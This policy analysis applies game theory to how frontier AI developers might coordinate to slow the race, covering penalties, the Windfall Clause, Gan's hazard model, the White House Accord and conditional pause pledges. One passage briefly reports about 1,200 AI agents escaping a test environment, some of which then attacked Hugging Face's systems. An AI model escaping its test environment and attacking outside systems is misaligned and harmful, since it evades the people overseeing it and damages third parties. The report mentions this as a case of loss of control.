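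Other explanations for the treaty's success give less credit to its design. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, had developed substitutes, which Heal and Kunreuther say made it profitable for the company to accept an end to CFCs. The US government also estimated that the health benefits of cutting CFCs would far exceed the cost to the United States even if it acted alone. On that estimate, the United States was in a harmony game, in which restraint is the best choice whatever the others do.

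Most likely, the first countries joined because of substitutes and domestic benefits, and many of the others joined because of trade rules and payments. The trade ban had little force until many countries had joined, so it can't explain why the first ones did.

AI developers have no comparable substitute for racing. DuPont could sell other chemicals to the same customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling advanced AI. The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging precedent for acting under uncertainty. DeSombre, a political scientist, notes that negotiations began before anyone was sure how serious the damage to the ozone layer was or how much it would cost to prevent. Governments started with partial cuts and tightened them as they learned more. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments could not adjust in this way because they had only one chance to contribute.

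### Who would have to join

In late 2026, the US companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available AI models. Chinese developers are some months behind but produce the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes the United States and China as far ahead of all other countries and notes that together they outspend the rest of the world.

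The three US companies could probably form a critical mass, but only for a while. Suppose the followers are six months behind and keep racing. If the leaders pause, the followers catch up in six months. If the leaders continue at half speed, it takes a year, and at 80% of full speed it takes two and a half years. (The time is the lead divided by the share of speed that the leaders give up.) Pacing therefore leaves more time than a pause to bring in Chinese developers. The followers might also take longer if they rely on copying the leaders, who would be giving them less to copy.

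Open-weight developers matter more than their place in the race suggests. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded, so others can keep improving it even if the developer later agrees to hold back. An open-weight developer would therefore need to join before its models reached the agreed limit.

There are fewer chip suppliers than developers. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced ones. These companies could refuse to supply developers outside an agreement, which would have the same effect as the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol. But they profit from the race and are unlikely to do so voluntarily, so governments would probably have to require it.

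Chips already sold would remain in use after a supply ban, and better algorithms let developers do more with them every year. A ban would also give China another reason to build up its own chip industry, which would make the ban less effective over time.

Governments could simplify the problem by reducing the number of players. Suppose the US government could bind three of the six developers in the example and the Chinese government the other three. The payoffs to each developer would be:

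- 10 if both groups hold back.
- 4 in the group that holds back and 5.5 in the group that races, if only one holds back.
- 2.5 if both groups race.

Each government would then want its developers to hold back whatever the other did, since each developer would get 10 rather than 5.5 if the other bloc held back, and 4 rather than 2.5 if it raced. Schelling showed that organising players into two blocs can change a game in this way. It works here because three developers already gain by holding back without the rest. Each government must also be able to stop its companies from leaving if the other bloc races, since each company would then get 4.5 by leaving and only 4 by staying. If both blocs hold back, no company gains by leaving.

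In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues saw little prospect of a binding agreement between the United States and China. In their view, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI industry when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. They thought rapid progress might become possible only after a crisis, as when the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety.

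In Granovetter's terms, a crisis would lower many thresholds at once. But an AI disaster could be too large to recover from, so waiting for one is dangerous. The Montreal Protocol is a partial counterexample, because governments signed it while the extent of the harm was still uncertain. By then, though, they had satellite images of a hole in the ozone layer, and AI developers have no equally clear evidence of the danger to show governments that doubt it.

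## How rules change developers' payoffs

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban made staying out more expensive than joining. Governments can change AI developers' payoffs similarly by fining those that race, making them pay for the harm they cause, or rewarding those that hold back. A rule can work without making racing a mistake in every case. If it turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, developers that are confident the others will hold back have reason to hold back too.

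### How large a penalty has to be

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, R = 4, T = 5, P = 2 and S = 0. If a regulator penalises any developer that races, and the expected penalty is f, racing is worth 5 − f when the rival holds back and 2 − f when the rival races. Restraint is still worth 4 and 0 in those two cases.

If f is below 1, racing is still the best reply to either choice. If f is between 1 and 2, the best reply is to match the rival's choice, so the game is an assurance game. Its belief threshold is (2 − f) / ((f − 1) + (2 − f)), which simplifies to 2 − f. If f is above 2, restraint is the best reply to either choice.

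| Expected penalty f | Game | Belief threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | – |
| 1.2 | Assurance game | 80% |
| 1.5 | Assurance game | 50% |
| 1.8 | Assurance game | 20% |
| 2.5 | Harmony | – |

A developer therefore needs a smaller expected penalty to hold back when it is more confident that its rival will hold back too. It needs an expected penalty of 2 if it is certain its rival will race, but only 1.2 if it is 80% sure its rival will hold back.

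A regulator should still set the penalty well above the minimum of 1. A penalty of 1.33 gives a threshold of 67%, at which cooperation collapsed among the students in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment. A penalty of 1.76 lowers the threshold to 24%, at which nearly all of the students cooperated.

A penalty too small to change what developers do only lowers their payoffs. With f = 1.2 and both developers still racing, each gets 0.8 instead of 2, and nobody is safer. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), which models the drug industry, warns that AI companies may come to treat fines as overhead. In that model, once an industry has nearly abandoned compliance, restoring it within a given time takes a somewhat larger incentive, which is a reason to introduce penalties early.

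The expected penalty, f, is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. An f of 1.5 could come from a fine of 3 with a 50% chance of detection, or from a fine of 15 with a 10% chance. But a developer can't pay more than it has. If the most it could pay is 10, a 10% chance of detection gives an f of at most 1, so no fine is large enough to bring f to 1.5. Wrongly fining careful developers also weakens deterrence. If a regulator catches 30% of racing developers but also fines 10% of careful ones, racing raises the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, and the fine has to be 7.5 to produce an f of 1.5.

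Bad publicity can serve as a penalty for unsafe development. In the simulations of *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), press coverage can lead developers to make safe products, unless the reporting is too unreliable or safety costs too much.

A rising penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game only if T − R is less than P − S. Joint restraint becomes stable when the penalty f exceeds T − R, and joint racing stops being stable when f exceeds P − S. In the example, T − R is 1 and P − S is 2. If T were 7, T − R would be 3, and a penalty of 2.5 would produce a game of chicken, in which a developer that expects its rival to hold back does better by racing.

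### Five factors and some instruments for each

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. These factors correspond to the five that Jervis listed for states, and are a convenient way to sort the tools available to governments and companies.

| Factor | What changes | Possible instruments |
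| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | p rises | Independent audits, visits to rivals' laboratories |
| Shared upside | R rises | Market access for products that pass safety tests |
| Low exposure | S rises | Subsidised safety work for careful developers that fall behind |
| Low advantage | T falls | Fines, pledges to share very large profits |
| Shared downside | P falls | Liability for harm |

Most instruments change more than one payoff. Fines and liability lower both T and P, since they cost a racing developer money whatever its rival does. A reward for restraint, such as the early access to new computing hardware that Askell and colleagues suggest, raises both R and S.

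Only changes to R and T can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In the example above, raising R or lowering T by 1.5 produces an assurance game with a threshold of 80%. Raising S or lowering P by 1.5 leaves a prisoner's dilemma, and so does any amount of trust. But if the developers are already in an assurance game, all five factors help. In the running example, raising R or S by 1, or lowering T or P by 1, reduces the threshold from 67% to 50%. Audits and help for developers that fall behind are therefore useful to companies that would match a rival's restraint, but they don't give other companies a reason to match it.

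A reward has the same effect on the threshold as a penalty of the same size, but it costs its funder most when everyone complies, whereas a regulator rarely has to impose a penalty that works. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* suggests rewards that need no direct public funding, such as priority review vouchers, which in the drug industry entitle a company to a faster official decision on a product.

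Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and the market keep drug companies from racing to the bottom on safety by making them bear more of the cost of failures. They expect these incentives to be weaker for AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and development may outpace the courts.

Liability deters the largest disasters least, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose racing adds a 1% chance of causing damage of 1,000. The expected damage is 10, but for a company worth 100, the expected penalty is only 1. If the disaster destroys the courts or the company, victims may collect nothing.

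Profit sharing makes winning less valuable and losing less bad. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, developers promise to give a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which developers trade safety for speed.

Suppose two developers each consider losing to the other as bad as a disaster, and each values a donated prize 60% as much as one it keeps. The leader is ahead by 0.4. Without the clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the clause commits both developers to donating 71% of the prize, the leader chooses full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71, and its rival's rises from 0 to 0.43.

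Bova and colleagues find that developers usually have more reason to join such a clause when the race is more dangerous. The clause also has to be believable, because a company that had just won an enormous prize might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts that were supposed to make it pay.

### What existing laws penalise

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. If racing brought that company an extra $2 billion, a $600 million fine would not deter it, even if the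 company were certain to be fined.

Both laws, however, let a developer advance as fast as it likes if it does the required assessments, disclosures and reports. They therefore reduce the payoff from one kind of racing, which is going faster by skipping safety work.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets California penalise those that don't follow their own. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but it also gives developers a reason to promise little. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, instead rewards developers that follow it with an easier way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused.

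The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a presidential order in June 2026 set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. In October, President Trump announced a task force of senior officials that was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

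### When sanctions backfire

A rule can also hold back development that was not very dangerous. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies this with an evolutionary model in which developers race in pairs for a prize and tend to copy whoever is doing better. In the main example, an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

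If the prize is much larger than any income along the way, the model reduces to four payoffs per unit of time. Let d be the probability of disaster for a developer that always ignores safety, and set R to 1. T is then 3(1 − d), P is 1.5(1 − d) and S is close to 0. The kind of game depends on d:

| Risk of disaster | Game | Behaviour that spreads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Unsafe |
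| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 67% to 78% | Assurance game, threshold above 50% | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Assurance game, threshold below 50% | Safe |

When the risk of disaster from unsafe development is between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though both developers would do better if both were safe. Han and colleagues argue that a short race needs regulation only in this range. At lower risk, enforcing safety makes developers worse off, and at higher risk, they become safe without a rule.

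A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), lets safe developers punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, for instance by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. Punishing also slows the punisher. If the sanction is strong enough to stop an unsafe rival completely, safe developers who punish have the advantage throughout the problem range, even if punishing stops their own progress too. But sanctions that greatly slow their target and barely slow the punisher also suppress fast development where the risk is below 33%.

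Rewards do not have that side effect. When safe developers help each other go faster, fast development still spreads if the risk is low. But in the problem range, rewards usually work no better than sanctions and often worse, partly because a safe developer does best by accepting help and giving none. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows the risk, though sanctions are stronger when it is known to be high.

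*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to use sanctions without knowing the level of risk. Developers choose whether to make a binding promise to be safe, and only those that break their promise are sanctioned. Where the risk is low, developers can decline to promise and move fast. Where the risk is higher, safe developers can identify those that refuse and stop taking precautions when dealing with them. In the problem range, this arrangement produces more safety than punishment alone.

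These results are a limited guide to catastrophic risk because the model measures the benefit to society by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else. A 30% risk of disaster counts as low because the extra speed makes up for it for the developers. If the disaster also harmed the public, a rule that prevented it could be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

The models also show why the size of a penalty matters. In *To regulate or not*, an unsafe developer that is caught loses its income for that round. In a short race, the prize is worth 100 per round and the whole market only 4, so losing that income hardly matters. In a long race, current income matters more than the prize, and a good chance of being caught is enough to keep unsafe development rare.

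### A contest for a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models frontier developers more closely, because a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins them all. It compares the speed that three equal developers choose for themselves with the speed that would be best for the three together. The race covers the "takeoff", the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

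Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A slower takeoff gives safety research more time, which lowers the danger at each later level of capability. Each developer that survives the takeoff has a valuable business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning this prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds of winning relative to a rival's by 2.5.

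A developer deciding whether to take one month longer compares three things:

- It gets its profits a month later, which costs 0.25% of its expected payoff.
- It becomes less likely to win the prize, which costs another 2.5%.
- It reduces only the danger from its own research, which is a third of the total.

The delay lowers the developer's payoff by 2.75%, and the developer gets only a third of the safety that a delay by all three would bring. Cutting the cumulative hazard by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by about 1% of its value, so the developer slows down only if a month's delay by all three would cut the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 points. If a rule slows all three equally, nobody's chance of winning changes and each gets the full reduction in hazard, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by 0.25 points, which is 1/33 of the cut a racing developer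 would need.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One holds back, two race | 0.06% and 35% | 69 and 20 months | 57% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

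When only one developer holds back as much as the common rule would require, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would under the rule. The other two slow down somewhat, because with one competitor out of contention, extra speed improves their chance of winning slightly less. But they are still racing, and either of them can cause the catastrophe.

The contest and the shared danger make each other worse. The chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 12% if speed did not affect who won, and to 33% if the contest remained but each developer took full account of the danger from its own research. Measures that shrink the prize therefore help a lot. Cutting it from half of the industry's value to a quarter would lower the chance to 49%.

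If each developer could choose only between the racing share of 50% and the common rule's share of 0.06%, the three would face a prisoner's dilemma. By Gan's formulas, a developer would get 1.59 if all three held back, 2.24 if it raced alone, 0.48 if all three raced, and 0.34 if it alone held back, where 1 is the value of one developer's business without the prize.

A developer gains 0.66 by racing if the others hold back, but only 0.14 if the others race too. As the penalty for racing rises, the game would therefore become chicken and then harmony, without becoming an assurance game in between. Joint restraint would be stable only if the expected penalty were at least 0.66, or about 41% of what each developer gets when all three hold back.

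Restraint is not self-enforcing in this model because each developer chooses its research share once, for the whole takeoff, and so cannot respond if another speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, and each holds back because its rival would otherwise start racing. The same threat would be credible here, since a developer whose rivals are racing does better by racing too (0.48) than by holding back alone (0.34). If the others noticed quickly enough, a developer that broke an agreement would end up closer to 0.48 than to 2.24. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, but that follows only if developers can't see and respond to each other's speed.

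Gan also finds that complete openness would slow the race as much as the common rule would. If every developer published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would take account of the whole danger because its research would advance everyone. In practice, developers publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also covers only the danger of AI escaping control, so it leaves out misuse of the published findings.

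### How far the calibration drives the numbers

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations, not estimates. Gan also assumes, rather than derives, that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability, and sets the importance of speed in the contest to the value that makes them choose that share. Without some such contest, the baseline model would not produce a race, because the other two forces are too weak.

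If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 44% of the difference between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the baseline. Both figures are averages over the order in which Gan removes the two forces. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the shared danger alone would make developers spend more than half their computing power on capability. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are below 12%, although they are not conditional on a takeoff at full speed.

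The figure of 69 months depends on delay costing the developers only 3% a year, with no loss of income from customers in the meantime. It also depends on safety knowledge growing with time. If that knowledge did not grow, a slower takeoff would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the developers down.

When Gan varied the model's inputs one at a time, a common rule remained much safer than racing, though the size of the difference was less robust. The model is stronger evidence that one developer's restraint achieves little than it is for any specific number of months a rule should add.

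### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports, each company agreed to set up four layers of controls:

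- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the heads of Microsoft were among those who attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

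The accord puts no limit on speed, so in Gan's model developers keep racing. Its audits could still make them do more safety work. If every developer raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, a slightly larger drop than one developer could achieve by holding back alone. But developers would also raise their spending on capability from 50% to 75%, since each step forward would be less dangerous. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

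Of the five factors, the accord mainly offers trust. An auditor's report could make a company more confident that its rivals are being careful, but only if the company sees it, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could both pass their audits without learning much about each other.

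Experience in other industries suggests that self-policing works better when a regulator backs it. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes, one run by nuclear plant operators and the other by chemical companies. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful sanctions.

The accord has become more specific since September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company is keeping its commitments.

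The accord allows that it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law. That would make the audits compulsory and could add a penalty for skipping them, but each developer would still choose its own speed.

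## Conditional commitments

Developers could also limit their speed by contract. Each would promise to hold back, and the promise would bind only if enough of the others made it too. Economists call this an assurance contract. A familiar example is crowdfunding, where a website takes the backers' money only if a project reaches its target.

### The dike and the pledge

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains the idea with a town about to be flooded by a river. A six-foot dike will save the town, but a lower one would be useless. Each resident can help build it or refuse, and the table gives a resident's payoffs under three rules.

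| Rule | If others refuse: refuse / help | If others help: refuse / help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No contract | 0 / −100 | 950 / 900 |
| Work starts only if enough people sign up | 0 / 0 | 950 / 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs up | 0 / 0 | 0 / 900 |

Without a contract, a resident may refuse to help because they fear their effort will be wasted or hope to free ride on everyone else's. A contract that takes effect only after enough people sign removes the fear, but residents can still free ride. If everyone has to sign, no one can free ride, and everyone helping becomes an equilibrium even among selfish people. Tabarrok credits this result to Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), among others.

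In the critical-mass example, each of the six developers gets 2k from holding back and k + 2.5 from racing, where k is the number of the other five that hold back. A pledge could commit its signers to hold back if at least four developers sign. If fewer signed, the pledge would lapse and all six would race.

| Other signers | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1 or 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
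| 3 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.5 |

Signing a conditional pledge to hold back is never worse for a developer than refusing, and it is better once three others have signed. A developer loses nothing by being the only signer, whereas holding back alone without a pledge gives it a payoff of 0. The pledge also needs no outside enforcement, because four developers are the critical mass and no signer gains by leaving.

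Nobody signing is still an equilibrium, because a single signature changes nothing. Even a small cost of signing makes that equilibrium harder to leave. Suppose the legal work costs 0.1. A developer that expects no other signatures then does better by refusing. If the others decide independently, it should sign if it thinks each is at least 16% likely to sign. Without the pledge, it needed to think each was at least 50% likely to hold back before doing so itself.

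### Free-riders and vetoes

The pledge works less well in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose racing is worth k + 5.5, so that it beats holding back whatever the others do. If three others have signed, signing is worth 6 and refusing 5.5, so a fourth player gains by signing. If four others have signed, signing is worth 8 and refusing 9.5, so a fifth does better by refusing. The pledge can therefore attract only four signers, who get 6 each while the two free-riders get 9.5 each, and all six players would rather be free-riders. A signer could also get 8.5 by secretly racing, so this pledge needs outside enforcement.

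If the pledge takes effect only when all six developers sign, none can refuse to sign and still benefit from the others' restraint. A developer that refuses gets 5.5 because everyone races, while one that adds the final signature gets 10. A developer that has signed would still gain 0.5 by cheating if nobody noticed.

Requiring all six developers to sign lets any one of them block the pledge, whether from hostility, by mistake or to extract better terms. If each is 90% likely to sign, a pledge that needs all six succeeds 53% of the time, while one that needs any four succeeds 98% of the time. Unanimity is therefore worth the risk only if developers would otherwise free-ride. In the assurance version of the game, outsiders gain by joining, so requiring unanimity gives each developer a veto without preventing any free-riding.

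### Paying the signers of a failed pledge

Tabarrok added a payment to people who sign a contract that fails. An entrepreneur offers a contract that needs K signatures. If it gets them, each signer pays a price and receives a public good worth more than that price. If it does not, the entrepreneur pays each signer a bonus. When K is the whole group, signing is the better choice whatever a person expects of the others, since even someone who expects the contract to fail would sign for the bonus. Tabarrok therefore calls this a dominant assurance contract.

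Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which each donor pays $80 towards something worth $100 to them. A donor gains $20 if the others also donate and collects the bonus if they don't.

With the six developers, a bonus of 0.2 would more than cover the 0.1 cost of signing, so it would no longer be an equilibrium for nobody to sign. If all six signed, the sponsor would pay nothing. The bonus doesn't have to cover the cost of holding back, which is far larger. It doesn't stop free-riding, though. In the prisoner's dilemma version with a threshold of four, there would still be only four signers.

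Refund bonuses have worked in the laboratory. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, gave groups of ten people two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for projects that were always worth more than that to the group. Without bonuses, campaigns that started slowly failed, usually by a wide margin. With an early bonus, people who contributed in the first minute would get back their money plus 20% if the campaign failed. This raised the success rate by more than half. Contributions continued in the second minute, when they no longer earned a bonus. Offering the bonus throughout worked about as well but cost more, because some campaigns failed at the last moment. A 10% bonus was less effective.

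In a later paper, *Signaling Quality* (2024), Cason and colleagues argue that offering a bonus signals a strong project, because an entrepreneur with a strong project is less likely to have to pay the bonus and so is more willing to offer one.

An AI pledge would be harder to run than a crowdfunding campaign. A website can hold people's money until the deadline, but a developer can't hand over its restraint in advance, so someone has to check that it keeps its promise. The sponsor also faces a large bill if one developer is determined to refuse. Tabarrok examines a case in which the entrepreneur doesn't know how much each person values the good. If those values are spread evenly and the group is large, the most profitable contract requires about half the group to contribute and succeeds only half the time.

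### What developers have promised

Calls for an unconditional pause have achieved little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a letter asking every developer to stop training the most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*) thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

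Anthropic did promise that year to pause training if its models outgrew its safeguards, regardless of what other developers did. On paper, this gave it a threshold of 0 in Granovetter's terms. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He said "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026), and added that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed to at least some minimum standards. The journalist Robert Wright pointed out that this was easy to say, since nobody expected all of Hassabis's rivals to be willing any time soon.

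In June the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, published a more definite statement. If other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slowed down, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". The pause would have to include well-resourced developers in several countries. The Institute added that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but left those points to later talks with other companies and policymakers.

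In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, objects that the charter never defines such a project or specifies when one is close, so the commitment has no fixed criteria.

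Some safety policies let a company loosen a promise if rivals don't match it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI had to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 presented some measures as recommendations to the whole industry, on the grounds that they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them.

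| Statement | Who must join | What triggers it | Who judges | On breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis, 2026 | All big AI companies, and in effect the world | Everyone's willingness | Nobody named | Nothing stated |
| Anthropic Institute, 2026 | Developers at or near the frontier, in several countries | Others verifiably slowing down | Left open | Nothing stated |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | One careful rival | The rival nearing AGI | OpenAI | Nothing stated |
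| OpenAI's framework, 2025 (lowers safeguards) | Nobody: one careless rival is enough | A risky release without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Not applicable |

A clause like OpenAI's fits an assurance game, where racing is the best response to racing. The clause could even deter a rival that fears a race from starting one. But it lets OpenAI's safeguards fall almost to the level of the least careful developer's, much as one player's low number reduced everyone's pay in Van Huyck's effort game.

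The promises to slow down have a different weakness, which is that developers can keep them without ever slowing down. Suppose Anthropic will slow down once Google has, and Google will slow down once Anthropic has. If neither ever does, both have kept their word. An assurance contract avoids this because it depends on other developers signing, not on their slowing down first. Once the last required developer signs, they all have to start slowing down together. None of the promises in the table works that way. To turn the Anthropic Institute's statement into a contract, Anthropic would have to name the developers that must sign, set a starting date and agree on a judge.

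### The petition, the essay and the replies

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' petition of July 2026, asks for "the technical and governance tools" to pace automated AI research. It is not a contract either, because it doesn't ask any company to slow down yet and its 1,386 signatories promised nothing themselves. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. He wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

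That month, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei cited the incident on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposes three steps. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes them:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
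- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that can break into software at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety checks before further development.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with other governments, including China's.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, and this was the only commitment without a condition. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination in the second step would need government support. He also wanted democracies to slow down by no more than the US lead over China.

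The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements for the third step by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Shared tests before release would be harder, followed by a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and full pacing or a pause would be hardest.

Amodei's rivals replied the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. None of the replies named a limit, a date or a judge. The replies made it more widely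 known that the leaders wanted a slower race, but each company could still wait for another to begin.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier AI development without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, the talk of pacing was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. But this test cannot distinguish sincere developers from insincere ones, because in an assurance game a sincere developer won't slow down alone either. A better test would be to ask each developer to sign a pledge that binds only if the others sign.

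The plan's treatment of China also drew criticism. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies Roussel and colleagues' model and finds that the essay assumes Subversion, where the leader holds back and the laggard does not. In that model, the laggard stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows. Yet the essay spends three paragraphs on restricting chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The state newspaper China Daily described the plan as a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Beijing is less likely to accept an agreement that is also meant to widen the US lead.

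### A pledge for researchers

A 2026 proposal comes closer to an assurance contract, but for individual researchers. Each would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough researchers across the frontier developers promised the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish the number of signers at each company, without naming the companies, so everyone could see how close the pledge was to taking effect.

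This design gives the promise a definite trigger, although the proposal does not specify how many signers are needed or how long the stoppage would last. Signing carries little risk as long as the website keeps names secret. The website must also confirm that signers work where they say they do, which is hard to do without exposing them.

Stopping work is much riskier. Companies could dismiss those who walk out, and foreign staff on some US visas would then have 60 days to find another employer to sponsor them. Nothing binds a signer to walk out. The stoppage would have to reach beyond the leading companies, or developers a few months behind would catch up. A walkout would also slow research less as AI systems do more of it by themselves.

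### The record on earlier promises

The best-studied voluntary commitments by AI companies are the eight that 16 companies made to the White House starting in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed how well the companies had kept them by breaking them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looking for public evidence of each up to the end of 2024.

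The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights well without disclosing how. But that possibility hardly matters for a conditional promise. If Anthropic will slow down only when others verifiably do, a rival that slows down without proof doesn't satisfy the condition.

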